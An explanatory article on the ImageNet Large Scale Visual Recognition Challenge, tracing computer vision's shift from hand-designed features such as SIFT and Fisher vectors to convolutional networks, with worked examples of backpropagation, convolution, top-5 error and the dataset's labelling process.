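# The ImageNet competition and the shift from hand-designed vision features to networks trained by backpropagation

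## How a computer learns to name what is in a photograph

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge was a yearly competition from 2010 to 2017 in which research teams built programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including bananas, screwdrivers and many breeds of dog. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto, now called AlexNet, won with an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which used hand-designed image measurements, had an error rate of 26.2%.

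The rate is the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a program's five allowed guesses matches the official label. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the winning network and reported both figures. The 15.3% entry had extra training images. Toronto's entry without them scored 16.4%, according to the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The gap between the winner and the runner-up was therefore ten or eleven percentage points, depending on which Toronto entry is counted. Both learned from labelled photographs, but they differed in how much of the system those examples could change.

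### An image as a grid of numbers

A grey digital image is a grid of pixels, each holding one brightness value. With the usual eight bits per value, the scale runs from 0 for black to 255 for white (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue, so an ordinary image of 800 by 600 pixels contains 1.44 million numbers (Johnson, 2019). The program has to use these numbers to produce a word for what the photograph shows.

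Giving a new photograph the label of whichever stored image has the most similar pixel values works badly, as a small example shows. Suppose a greyscale image six pixels wide and six high is black except for a vertical line of brightness 10 in the third column. If the line moves one column to the left, a person would call it the same picture, but twelve of the 36 pixels change, six where the line was and six where it is now, for a total difference of 120. An entirely black image differs from the original in only six pixels, for a total of 60, so it counts as a better match than the image with the line moved by one pixel.

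Photographs have the same problem on a larger scale. Johnson points out that all the pixels change when the camera moves. Yamins (2016), writing about how brains cope with the same problem, adds that rotation, deformation and lighting also alter the raw input in complicated ways, and that the faces of two different people can have very similar pixel values. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf. Photographs of two Samoyeds in different poses and surroundings may have very different pixels, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same position on similar backgrounds may have very similar ones. A useful description of an image has to keep the small differences between dog and wolf and discard the much larger ones caused by pose and background.

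### Designed features and learned features

A program can compare images by their features rather than their pixels. A feature is a number computed from an image, such as how sharply the brightness changes from left to right at some spot, and a long list of features can stand in for the image. For decades, people usually wrote the rules that turned pixels into features, and a learning procedure then fitted a classifier to the resulting lists. The systems that won the competition in 2010 and 2011 followed this design, with features such as SIFT and Fisher vectors.

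The classifier was usually linear, meaning it multiplied each feature by a weight, added up the products and compared the sum with a threshold. With many categories, each had its own weights, and the classifier chose the category with the highest sum. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes an early linear classifier, the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. It read images of 20 by 20 pixels through 400 photosensors, computed a weighted sum of their outputs, and put each image in one of two classes according to whether the sum was positive. Whenever it got an image wrong, it adjusted its weights a little. If some set of weights could sort all the images correctly, the Perceptron would make only a limited number of mistakes before it found one.

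That condition is demanding because a weighted sum can only divide its inputs along a straight line, or the flat equivalent when there are more than two inputs. Birchfield demonstrates this limit with points on a plane, where one class forms a disk and the other a ring around it. A search over 2,000 directions, with 61 positions for each, found no line that classified more than 74.2% of the points correctly.

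Someone who notices the ring can get around this with a hand-designed feature, each point's distance from the centre, after which a single threshold separates the classes. The alternative is to put an extra layer of weights in front of the classifier and let training determine what that layer computes. A network with four units in the extra layer classified all of Birchfield's points correctly, though nobody had given it distance from the centre as a feature.

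The useful feature for a ring is easy to see, but finding features that distinguish dogs from wolves in every pose takes a good deal of engineering skill and knowledge of the subject. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that most people in computer vision believed a vision system needed careful hand design, based on a detailed understanding of the task. They are hardly neutral, since the network was theirs, but Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the competition, describe the change similarly. With enough data and computing power, they write, teams could train networks directly on images and do without "multi-stage hand-tuned pipelines".

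### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below and then applies a simple nonlinear function to it. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, two layers of weighted sums would reduce to one, and the network could do no better on the ring than a straight line does. The last layer produces one score per category, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

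Training starts from small random weights. If the weights all started at zero, the units in a layer would receive identical corrections and never become different from one another. Birchfield's four-unit network, started that way, stayed at 50%. Training also needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. Classification networks use a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, typically minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct category. If that probability is 0.9, the loss for the image is about 0.1; if it is 0.01, the loss is 4.6. A count of mistakes would give no guidance, because a tiny change in one weight usually changes no answers.

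The loss depends on every weight in the network. For each weight w, the derivative dLoss/dw gives the rate at which the loss would rise if w grew slightly, and the full set of these derivatives is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

w := w − (learning rate) × (dLoss/dw)

The learning rate is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. LeCun and colleagues compare the loss to a hilly landscape, where the weights are the coordinates and each update is a step downhill. Computing the exact slope would require going through the whole training collection for every step, so in practice programs use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small random batch of perhaps 32 or 256 images, updates the weights, and repeats with another batch.

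### Backpropagation through two weights

The formula is only useful if one can find the derivatives. This is easy for a weight in the last layer, but a weight in an early layer affects the loss through every layer above it, so backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards. According to LeCun and colleagues, it is just a practical use of the chain rule from calculus, and several groups discovered it independently in the 1970s and 1980s. The classic statement is *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), which stressed that hidden units, the ones between input and output, come to represent useful features of the task during training.

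Suppose a network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with two weights in a chain. The input is x = 2, the weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, and the right answer is t = 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the loss be half the squared error. The forward pass computes the output:

- h = max(0, w₁ × x) = 0.5 × 2 = 1
- y = w₂ × h = 2 × 1 = 2
- Loss = ½ × (y − t)² = ½ × (−1)² = 0.5

The output is too low by 1. The backward pass now asks how the loss responds to each quantity in turn, beginning with the last:

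- dLoss/dy = y − t = −1
- dLoss/dw₂ = dLoss/dy × h = −1 × 1 = −1
- dLoss/dh = dLoss/dy × w₂ = −1 × 2 = −2
- dLoss/dw₁ = dLoss/dh × x = −2 × 2 = −4

The ReLU contributes a factor of 1 here because its input is positive. With a negative input, the factor would be 0, and w₁ would get no correction from this example. Both derivatives are negative, so both weights should grow. With a learning rate of 0.05, w₁ becomes 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and w₂ becomes 2 + 0.05 = 2.05. Running the network again gives h = 1.4 and y = 2.87, and the loss drops from 0.5 to about 0.008.

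The step size matters a good deal. At a learning rate of 0.1, the output overshoots to 3.78 and the loss falls only to 0.30. At 0.2, the output reaches 5.72 and the loss rises to 3.7, far higher than at the start.

The −4 can be checked without calculus. Raising w₁ from 0.50 to 0.51 while keeping w₂ at 2 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.4608, a rate of about −3.9. Training a whole network this way would require a separate run of the network for each weight, and AlexNet had 60 million weights. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in a single backward sweep, because it calculates quantities such as dLoss/dh once and reuses them for the weights in earlier layers.

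### Convolution and pooling

A plain network of this kind is poorly suited to images. If every unit in the first layer has a weight for every input number, an 800 by 600 colour photograph requires 1.44 million weights per unit. Each position also has its own weights, so what the network learns about edges in the top left corner does not help it detect edges in the bottom right. A convolutional network connects each unit in its early layers to only a small patch of the image and uses the same weights for every patch. This shared set of weights is called a filter. A 3 by 3 filter has nine weights for a grey image and 27 for a colour one, regardless of the image's size.

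To apply a filter, lay it over a patch, multiply each weight by the pixel under it, add up the nine products, write down the sum, and move along by one pixel. The following filter gives a high value where a column of pixels is brighter than the columns on either side:

```
-1   2  -1
-1   2  -1
-1   2  -1
```

Try it on the six-by-six image with the line of brightness 10. When the middle of the filter lies over the line, the sum is 3 × 2 × 10 = 60. One column to either side it is −30. The filter fits into four positions across and four down, so the result is a four-by-four grid, known as a feature map. The ReLU then sets the negative values to zero. Finally, max pooling divides the map into blocks of two by two and keeps only the largest number in each, which leaves a grid of two by two. All rows of these images are alike, so one row of each grid is enough:

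| Image | Row of pixels | After the filter | After the ReLU | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line in column 3 | 0 0 10 0 0 0 | −30 60 −30 0 | 0 60 0 0 | 60 0 |
| Line in column 2 | 0 10 0 0 0 0 | 60 −30 0 0 | 60 0 0 0 | 60 0 |
| Line in column 4 | 0 0 0 10 0 0 | 0 −30 60 −30 | 0 0 60 0 | 0 60 |
| No line | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 |

The lines in columns 3 and 2, which differed in twelve pixels, now give the same output, and the black image that had seemed the better match gives a different one. Changing the brightness of every pixel by the same amount doesn't affect the output either, because the filter's weights add up to zero. The tolerance for movement is limited, since a line in column 4 falls into the next pooling block and shifts the output. Networks gain more tolerance by stacking several rounds of convolution and pooling.

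A person chose the nine numbers in that filter, so its output is a hand-designed feature. In a convolutional network, the numbers start out random and backpropagation adjusts them, adding together the corrections from all the positions where the filter was applied. Birchfield notes that the first-layer filters of trained networks often end up looking like the edge detectors people had designed decades earlier. According to LeCun and colleagues, units in later layers respond to arrangements of edges, then to parts of familiar objects, then to whole objects.

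Birchfield also tested how well the two kinds of network recognise shapes that have moved. The task was to tell a plus sign from a circle in images of 16 by 16 pixels, with the shapes near the centre during training and near the corners in the test. Both networks classified every training image correctly. On the test images, the plain network's accuracy fell to 73.3%, while the convolutional network's stayed at 100%. The test favoured the convolutional network, whose last step pooled over the entire image and so discarded position, the main thing that had changed.

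Designed and learned systems differ in degree, because people still design a good part of a learned system. They build in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern is the same pattern wherever it appears. Krizhevsky and colleagues call these "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images", and say that a network needs such prior knowledge to make up for the data it lacks.

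### Training, validation and test sets

A network with enough weights can get all its training images right by memorising them. Birchfield trained a convolutional network on just 12 noisy images of plus signs and circles. It correctly classified all 12, but only 72.7% of 150 other images. The loss on those other images was lowest after 277 of the 400 passes through the training images, then rose while the training loss kept falling, a pattern called overfitting.

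Researchers split their images into three sets. They use the training set to fit the network's weights, and the validation set to choose what gradient descent does not adjust, such as the number of layers, the learning rate and when to stop training. They use the test set to measure how well the finished system performs. For the 2010 competition, Krizhevsky and colleagues report roughly 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 150,000 test images.

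A third set is needed because choosing between systems by their validation scores is itself a kind of fitting, even though the validation images aren't used to fit the weights. If 1,000 programs each answer a hundred yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, they will average about 50 correct answers, but the best of them will probably have about 66. That program's 66% is due to luck, and on a hundred new questions it would most likely score near 50. A larger test set reduces this effect but does not remove it, and each decision a team makes after looking at a test score makes the next score a little less trustworthy.

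The organisers guarded against this by collecting new photographs for the test and releasing them without labels. Teams submitted their answers to a server, which scored them, as Russakovsky and colleagues explain. The 2010 test labels later became public, so Krizhevsky and colleagues ran most of their experiments on that year's images. The organisers kept the test labels for later years, including 2012, private.

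## Building ImageNet and setting the rules of the competition, 2006 to 2010

Hidden test labels and a common score are older than the ImageNet competition. They became standard practice because DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, needed a way to measure progress in artificial intelligence. DARPA had paid for much of the early work in the field, and researchers had promised machines that would translate languages or recognise objects within months or a few years. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system". Little came of such promises, the government cut its funding, and DARPA's staff had to work out whether researchers were making any progress.

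In the late 1980s the agency settled on what is now called the common task framework, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026). Researchers worked on one narrow, concrete problem with public data, and their systems were scored on separate data that the systems had never seen. Modern benchmarks add a public ranking. In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, Liberman (2010) credits Jelinek with helping to make this kind of contest the normal way to do research in many fields, and ranks that above his technical work.

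### Caltech 101 and PASCAL VOC

In 2003, researchers at the California Institute of Technology put together Caltech 101, one of computer vision's first standard tests for many categories. It had 9,146 images of 101 kinds of object, including watches, ants and pianos, and teams usually trained on 15 to 30 images per category. The images were easier than ordinary photographs. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, 2009) repeats a common complaint that the images had little clutter, showed objects in few poses, and had been lined up by hand.

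Everingham and colleagues were describing their own alternative, a yearly competition that a European research network called PASCAL had run since 2005. It began with four classes (cars, motorbikes, bicycles and people) and grew to ten in 2006 and twenty in 2007. For the 2007 edition the organisers downloaded 500,000 photographs from Flickr, reasoning that people who take holiday pictures aren't thinking about object recognition. The collection was still biased. It had too many Christmas trees, because Flickr listed recent pictures first and the organisers downloaded them in January. The next year they added random dates to their searches.

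PASCAL VOC hid its test labels and scored entries on a server, as the ImageNet competition later did. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, 2014) reports that teams could enter each method only once, and that the organisers urged them to tune on the validation images and run the finished system on the test images a single time.

VOC was hard to expand. Its annotators marked every object of all twenty classes in every image, which took around 700 person-hours in 2008, and the organisers worried that annotators could not keep many more classes in mind. In 2010 the dataset had 19,737 images and still covered twenty classes.

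### Li's plan and the doubts about it

Fei-Fei Li, who had helped make Caltech 101, started thinking about a far larger collection of images in 2006, as a new professor at the University of Illinois. Most of her colleagues were looking for better algorithms, but Li thought even the best algorithm would do badly if the examples it learned from did not show how varied the world is. Five pictures of cats can show at most five camera angles and five kinds of lighting. The ImageNet team says on its website that it also built the collection because the field needed a clear shared goal and a good test for it.

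Li based her plan on WordNet, a database of English begun at Princeton in the 1980s that arranges words by meaning. Christiane Fellbaum, who worked on WordNet, had thought of attaching a picture to each word. Li wanted hundreds or thousands for each. She began the project after moving to Princeton in 2007.

Li first thought of paying undergraduates $10 an hour to find images for ImageNet, but by a rough calculation the job would have taken 90 years. Having a program choose the pictures would have been quicker, but would have limited the collection to what programs could already recognise. Li has said that the project won none of the federal grants she applied for, and that one reviewer called it shameful for Princeton to research such a thing. A graduate student solved the labour problem by telling Li about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small online tasks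 for small payments.

When the team presented ImageNet at a conference in 2009, the organisers gave it a poster but no talk. Some researchers asked why anyone would attempt thousands of objects when programs could not yet handle one. The question was reasonable, and there was still little evidence for the plan. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) showed that clean data helped. The team took test photographs of 16 kinds of animal, shrank all the images to 32 by 32 pixels, and classified each photograph by the labels of the 100 stored images with the most similar pixels. This worked better with images that people had checked than with raw search results. Comparing hand-designed SIFT features at full resolution worked much better still. The experiments used existing methods on a small set of animals, so they gave little evidence of what a million images might make possible.

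### From WordNet to labelled photographs

The team took its categories from the about 80,000 nouns in WordNet. Each category stands for one meaning, so the bank of a river and a bank that holds money are separate entries. "Is a" links join the categories into a tree. A husky is a working dog, which is a dog, which is a canine, and so on up to mammal. Deng and colleagues had 147 categories of dog.

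The team searched for candidate pictures of each category by typing its synonyms into several image search engines. Each engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand results per query, so the team wrote more queries. If a word from a category higher in the tree also appeared in the category's WordNet definition, they added that word to the synonym. For example, they searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using versions of WordNet in those languages. After removing duplicates, they had over 10,000 candidates per category on average. They needed that many to get the 500 to 1,000 good pictures they wanted, because only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

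Mechanical Turk workers then sorted the candidate images. Each worker saw a batch of images, a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that contained the object, even if it was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered. Workers made mistakes, and they disagreed on the finer categories. In an example from Deng and colleagues, six workers judged whether three photographs showed a "Burmese cat". They split three to three on the first and four to two on the second, and agreed only on the third.

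Asking ten people about every picture would have solved this at great expense. The team did it only for a random sample from each category, with at least ten votes per image. From the sample they estimated how likely a picture was to be right after any given combination of votes. For the remaining pictures they collected votes one after another until the estimate passed a fixed threshold. The estimates for two categories were:

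| Votes so far | "Cat" | "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 1 no | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 2 no | 0.02 | 0.12 |

With a threshold of 0.95, a picture of a cat is accepted after two yes votes, but a picture of a Burmese cat needs more than three. A single no vote is also weaker evidence against a Burmese cat than against a cat, because many people would not recognize the breed.

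The first release, in 2009, had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. By the end of April 2010, some 49,000 workers in 167 countries had gone through more than 160 million candidate images, and the collection held 14,197,122 of them, about one in eleven, in 21,841 categories.

Deng and colleagues asked a separate group of people to check a sample of categories and found that 99.7% of the images were correctly labeled. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 of the competition's test images themselves and found five mistakes, the same error rate. In both checks, people judged only whether the named object was in the picture. Choosing the best name out of a thousand is harder, and later studies that came closer to testing this found many more doubtful labels.

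### The 2010 competition

In late 2009 the vision researcher Alexander Berg joined Li and Deng, and the three approached the PASCAL organisers about running a joint competition. In April 2010 Li sent out the call for entries, *Announcing the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC2010)*, which presented the contest as a complement to VOC, with 1,000 categories to VOC's 20. Teams could download the training images from 3 May and the test images from 16 June. They had until 30 August to submit, and met at the VOC workshop in Crete in September.

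The organisers also offered a basic recognition program and ready-made features for every image, so that more people could take part. The features were SIFT measurements, already grouped into a fixed vocabulary (ImageNet, 2010). The organisers evidently expected most entrants to start from hand-designed features, and teams that did could skip a lot of computing.

The 1,000 classes did not overlap. If "dog" had been a class, "husky" could not have been one, because every husky would have had two correct answers. In the first year the organisers drew classes at random from ImageNet and threw out the obscure ones. Training images came from ImageNet itself. For validation and testing they gathered 200,000 new photographs by the same procedure and removed any duplicates from the training data, so no team could look up an answer in the public collection. Russakovsky and colleagues give the sizes:

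| Year | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,261,406 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| 2011 | 1,229,413 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 2012 to 2014 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

The 2010 total is 74 times the size of that year's VOC dataset. Validation and test images were divided equally among the classes (50 and 100 per class in most years), but the number of training images varied, ranging from 732 to 1,300 per class from 2012 onward. The test set was large enough that chance had little effect on the scores. For an error rate near 26%, Russakovsky and colleagues calculated a 99.9% confidence interval of about half a percentage point either way.

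The organisers released the test images but kept the labels private. They decided against publishing the labels and trusting teams to score themselves, because that would make it too easy to fit a system to the test. They also decided against withholding the images and running every team's software themselves, which was impractical with so many images. After each competition closed, researchers could still use the evaluation server up to twice a week throughout the year. In 2014 the organisers wrote that nobody had abused it, but a team broke the limit the following year.

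### Why systems had five guesses

The organisers recorded one label per image, the category for which the picture had been collected. Marking every object in every image, as VOC did, was infeasible because 1,000 classes and 1.46 million images would have required about 1.5 billion yes-or-no answers.

Scoring was difficult because a photograph could show several objects but have only one label. Russakovsky and colleagues describe a photograph labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. A program that answers "apple" would be marked wrong, even though the picture doesn't indicate which fruit the organisers chose as the label. Allowing five guesses lets the program name both.

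For each test image i, let Cᵢ be the official label and cᵢ₁ to cᵢ₅ the five guesses. Let dᵢⱼ be 0 if guess j matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. Over N test images,

top-5 error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

The minimum is 0 as soon as one guess is right, and then the image counts as correct. Here is an invented test of four images:

| Official label | Five guesses, most confident first | dᵢ₁ to dᵢ₅ | Minimum |
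|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | apple, strawberry, lemon, fig, pineapple | 1 0 1 1 1 | 0 |
| Banana | banana, lemon, orange, fig, pineapple | 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 |
| Violin | cello, guitar, violin, banjo, harp | 1 1 0 1 1 | 0 |
| Ladle | spatula, strainer, bowl, frying pan, corkscrew | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 |

The top-5 error is 1/4, or 25%. If only the first guess counted, the program would get three of the four wrong. Five different guesses picked at random from 1,000 classes would give an error of 99.5%.

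In the violin row, the picture may contain no cello, and the program may simply have confused two similar instruments. As with the apple, allowing extra guesses keeps this from counting as an error, so a low top-5 error can hide many confusions between similar categories.

At first the organisers calculated two scores besides top-5 error. One was the error on the first guess alone. The other penalised mistakes more heavily the further apart the two categories were in the WordNet tree, so confusing two breeds of dog was penalised less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three scores ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

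### Comparing one year with another

The organisers changed the list of classes twice. In 2011 they added a task in which programs also had to draw a box around the object. This made little sense for classes like "New Zealand beach", so they dropped such classes, replacing 321 of the 1,000 in all. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, which brought the number of breeds to 120. The list did not change after that, and only 639 classes were used in every year from 2010 to 2014.

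Russakovsky and colleagues consider the yearly results comparable because the number of classes and the approximate number of images hardly changed. This is fair for large differences but less convincing for small ones, since a thousand categories that include 120 dog breeds may be harder than a thousand with few dogs. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and some of that drop could be due to the new classes. Comparisons within a single year don't have this problem, and neither do those from 2012 to 2014, when both the classes and the test images stayed the same. The drawback of keeping the test images was that researchers kept testing their systems on the same 100,000 photographs.

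### Criticism of how the team collected pictures of people

ImageNet took 2,832 of its categories from WordNet's branch of nouns for people. Crawford and Paglen (2019), in *Excavating AI*, found slurs among them, along with judgements of character that no photograph can support, such as "kleptomaniac". A picture of a child in sunglasses was filed under "failure, loser". Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2021), in *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, criticised the project's assumptions more broadly. They argued that its makers treated the accumulation of data as good in itself, treated the meaning of a picture as something to compute from workers' votes, and kept those workers out of sight.

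The voting rule should in principle have caught the worst of this, but a majority vote does not distinguish a shared stereotype from something visible in the image. Deng and colleagues had noted that when workers could not reach a majority on any image, pictures probably could not illustrate the category. Workers can agree about a stereotype as readily as about a cat, however, so a category that pictures cannot illustrate could still pass the vote.

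The ImageNet team began reviewing these categories before Crawford and Paglen's essay came out, and took the full collection offline during the review. In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020), Yang, Qinami and colleagues judged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories potentially offensive and another 1,081 impossible to recognise by sight, which left 158. In 2021 the team removed all but 130.

The competition's own list had much less of this problem, since only three of its 1,000 classes were kinds of people: scuba diver, groom and ballplayer. But people also appear in pictures of other things, and the team found at least one face in 243,198 of the competition's images, or 17%. In 2021 it released a version with the faces blurred, and networks trained on it were nearly as accurate as those trained on the original images. Neither change addressed the complaint about the workers or the use of photographs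 from the web without asking the people in them.

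## The hand-designed systems that won in 2010 and 2011

Eleven teams entered the first competition in 2010. NEC-UIUC, a group from NEC Laboratories America, the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and Rutgers, won with a top-5 error of 28.2%. Xerox Research Centre Europe (XRCE) came second with 33.6%, then won in 2011 with 25.8% against three other teams.

The two systems had the same overall design. They divided a photograph into thousands of small overlapping patches and described each patch with a hand-designed list of numbers. They then combined these lists into one very long list for the whole image and passed it to 1,000 linear classifiers, one per category. This design was several years old by 2010. Lin, Lv and colleagues (2011), in *Large-scale Image Classification*, describe the 2010 winner and claim only faster ways of running existing classification methods on 1.2 million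 images. The example here is a photograph of a monarch butterfly, one of the categories on which their system did best.

### Describing a patch: SIFT, HOG and LBP

SIFT, short for scale-invariant feature transform, describes a patch by the directions in which its brightness changes. David Lowe developed it mainly to find the same object or scene in two photographs. The method in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) first searches for distinctive points, about 2,000 in an image of 500 by 500 pixels, and then describes the patch around each one. The competition teams skipped the search and placed patches of several sizes on a dense grid.

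Suppose one patch covers part of the butterfly's wing. SIFT measures the brightness gradient at 16 by 16 points in the patch. If the pixel to the right of a point has brightness 90, the one to the left 50, the one above 70 and the one below 40, then brightness rises by 40 from left to right and by 30 from bottom to top. These two differences form an arrow of length √(40² + 30²) = 50, pointing 37 degrees above the horizontal.

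The next step divides the patch into a grid of 4 by 4 cells and adds up the lengths of the arrows in each cell by direction, using eight bins 45 degrees apart. The arrow at 37 degrees falls between two bins, so about 41 of its length goes to the 45-degree bin and 9 to the 0-degree bin. Arrows near the border of a cell also count partly towards the next cell, and those far from the centre of the patch count for less. Because of this sharing, the totals change gradually when the patch moves a little. Sixteen cells with eight bins each give 128 numbers, which form the patch's descriptor.

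Finally, SIFT corrects for lighting. Adding 20 to every pixel value leaves the descriptor unchanged, because it depends only on differences between pixels. Doubling every pixel value doubles all 128 numbers, so SIFT rescales the descriptor to length 1, which cancels the doubling. It then lowers any value above 0.2 to 0.2 and rescales again, because a glancing light can make a few gradients very large without changing their directions much.

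Lowe borrowed the tolerance for small shifts from a model of neurons in the visual cortex. He cites an earlier experiment on computer models of objects turned by 20 degrees, in which allowing gradients to shift raised recognition from 35% to 94%. He chose the other settings by trial. A single cell described a patch poorly, and results improved up to a 4 by 4 grid with eight directions, but finer descriptors did worse on distorted images. He set the cap of 0.2 using pictures of the same objects under different lighting. All of this tuning was for matching points between images, without labels such as "monarch butterfly".

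HOG, or histogram of oriented gradients, also counts gradient directions in small cells, but adjusts each cell's contrast relative to its neighbours. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced it in 2005 for finding people in photographs. LBP, or local binary patterns, describes texture by comparing each pixel with its eight neighbours. It writes 1 for each neighbour at least as bright as the pixel and 0 for each darker one. If the centre is 50 and the neighbours, in order around it, are 60, 55, 40, 30, 20, 45, 70 and 80, the pattern is 11000011. The descriptor counts how often each pattern occurs in the patch.

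Lin and colleagues say they combined HOG and LBP because HOG captures mostly shape and LBP mostly texture. The same team lists SIFT and LBP instead on the ImageNet results page. The difference matters little here because HOG and SIFT measure nearly the same thing.

### From thousands of patches to one list

The butterfly photograph now consists of several thousand descriptors, but a linear classifier needs a single list of fixed length. The usual solution was the bag of visual words, named after the practice of describing a text by its word counts. A clustering program groups a large sample of descriptors from many images, and the centres of the groups become the codewords in a codebook of typical patches. The system then assigns each patch in a new photograph to the nearest codeword and counts how many patches each codeword receives.

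Counting discards a lot. Imagine that descriptors were single numbers, with codewords at 0 and 10. Descriptors of 1 and 4 would both count as "0", though they may come from quite different patches. NEC-UIUC used two ways of keeping more of this information:

- Local coordinate coding describes a patch as a mixture of nearby codewords. A descriptor of 3 becomes 0.7 of the first codeword and 0.3 of the second, because 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3. In the real system the program found the 20 nearest codewords and the weights, adding up to 1, that best reproduced the descriptor.
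- Super-vector coding assigns the patch to its nearest codeword and also stores the difference between the two, here 3 − 0 = 3, separately for each number in the descriptor.

Speed was one reason for these choices. Lin, Lv and colleagues (2010) reported in their workshop slides, *ImageNet classification*, that an older coding method took about ten minutes on an ordinary image of 7,000 patches, while their simplified version of local coordinate coding took two seconds. At that rate, 1.2 million images would still take 28 days, so the team spread the work over about a hundred parallel processes.

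After coding, the program pools the codes of all patches by averaging them or by taking the largest value at each position in the code. Pooling removes all information about the patches' locations, so blue patches above green ones give the same result as green above blue. A spatial pyramid keeps some of that information by pooling several regions separately and joining the results. XRCE used eight regions in 2010: the whole image, three horizontal stripes and four quarters. The butterfly's wings would contribute to the list for the whole image and to the lists for the stripes and quarters they occupied.

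### The Fisher vector

XRCE replaced the codebook with a statistical model of typical patches. An image's Fisher vector measures how its patches differ from that model. The model is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of K bell-shaped clouds in the space of descriptors:

u(x) = Σₖ wₖ uₖ(x)

Cloud k has a weight wₖ, the share of patches it accounts for, as well as a mean μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ for each of the D numbers in a descriptor. XRCE fitted its mixture to a million descriptors. Each cloud does the job of a codeword, except that a descriptor can belong partly to several. The share of descriptor xₜ that belongs to cloud k is

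γₜ(k) = wₖ uₖ(xₜ) / Σⱼ wⱼ uⱼ(xₜ)

For a new photograph, the program calculates how the means and standard deviations would have to change to make the photograph's patches more probable. This requires the derivatives of log u(xₜ):

- With respect to μₖ: γₜ(k) × (xₜ − μₖ) / σₖ²
- With respect to σₖ: γₜ(k) × [(xₜ − μₖ)² / σₖ³ − 1/σₖ]

These are gradients, as in backpropagation, but the program does not use them to update anything. They themselves become the description of the image. Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, rescale them so that values from different clouds are comparable, and average over the T patches:

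- Mean part: 1/(T√wₖ) × Σₜ γₜ(k) × (xₜ − μₖ)/σₖ
- Variance part: 1/(T√(2wₖ)) × Σₜ γₜ(k) × [(xₜ − μₖ)²/σₖ² − 1]

A small example shows what this adds to counting. Let descriptors again be single numbers, and let the model have two clouds with means 0 and 10, standard deviations of 1 and weights of 0.5. The clouds are so far apart that each descriptor belongs almost entirely to one of them. Two images with four patches each then give:

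| Image | Descriptors | Counts per cloud | Mean part | Variance part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, 1, 9, 11 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 10, 10 | 2, 2 | 0.71, 0 | 0, −0.5 |

Both images have the same bag of visual words, but their Fisher vectors differ. Image A fits the model exactly, so its Fisher vector is all zeros. In image B, the patches near the first cloud lie above its mean, which gives the 0.71. The patches near the second cloud are bunched more tightly than usual, which gives the −0.5.

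The zeros for image A are useful because they mean that ordinary background nearly cancels out. Sánchez and colleagues suppose that a share ω of a photograph's patches is specific to that image and the rest are typical. The typical patches contribute almost nothing, since the model already fits them as well as it can, so the whole vector is roughly proportional to ω. A butterfly that fills the frame would then give a longer vector than the same butterfly far away, though both vectors would point in the same direction. Rescaling every vector to length 1 removes this difference in length. Before rescaling, the program replaces each value with the square root of its magnitude and keeps the original sign, which evens out vectors dominated by a few large values.

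### Why the lists were so long

With K clouds and D numbers in each descriptor, a Fisher vector has length 2KD, because it has one mean value and one variance value for each cloud and each descriptor number. XRCE first shortened the SIFT descriptors from 128 numbers to D = 64 with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of the original numbers that vary most. With K = 256 clouds, this gives 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 numbers per region, compared with 256 for a bag of visual words with 256 codewords.

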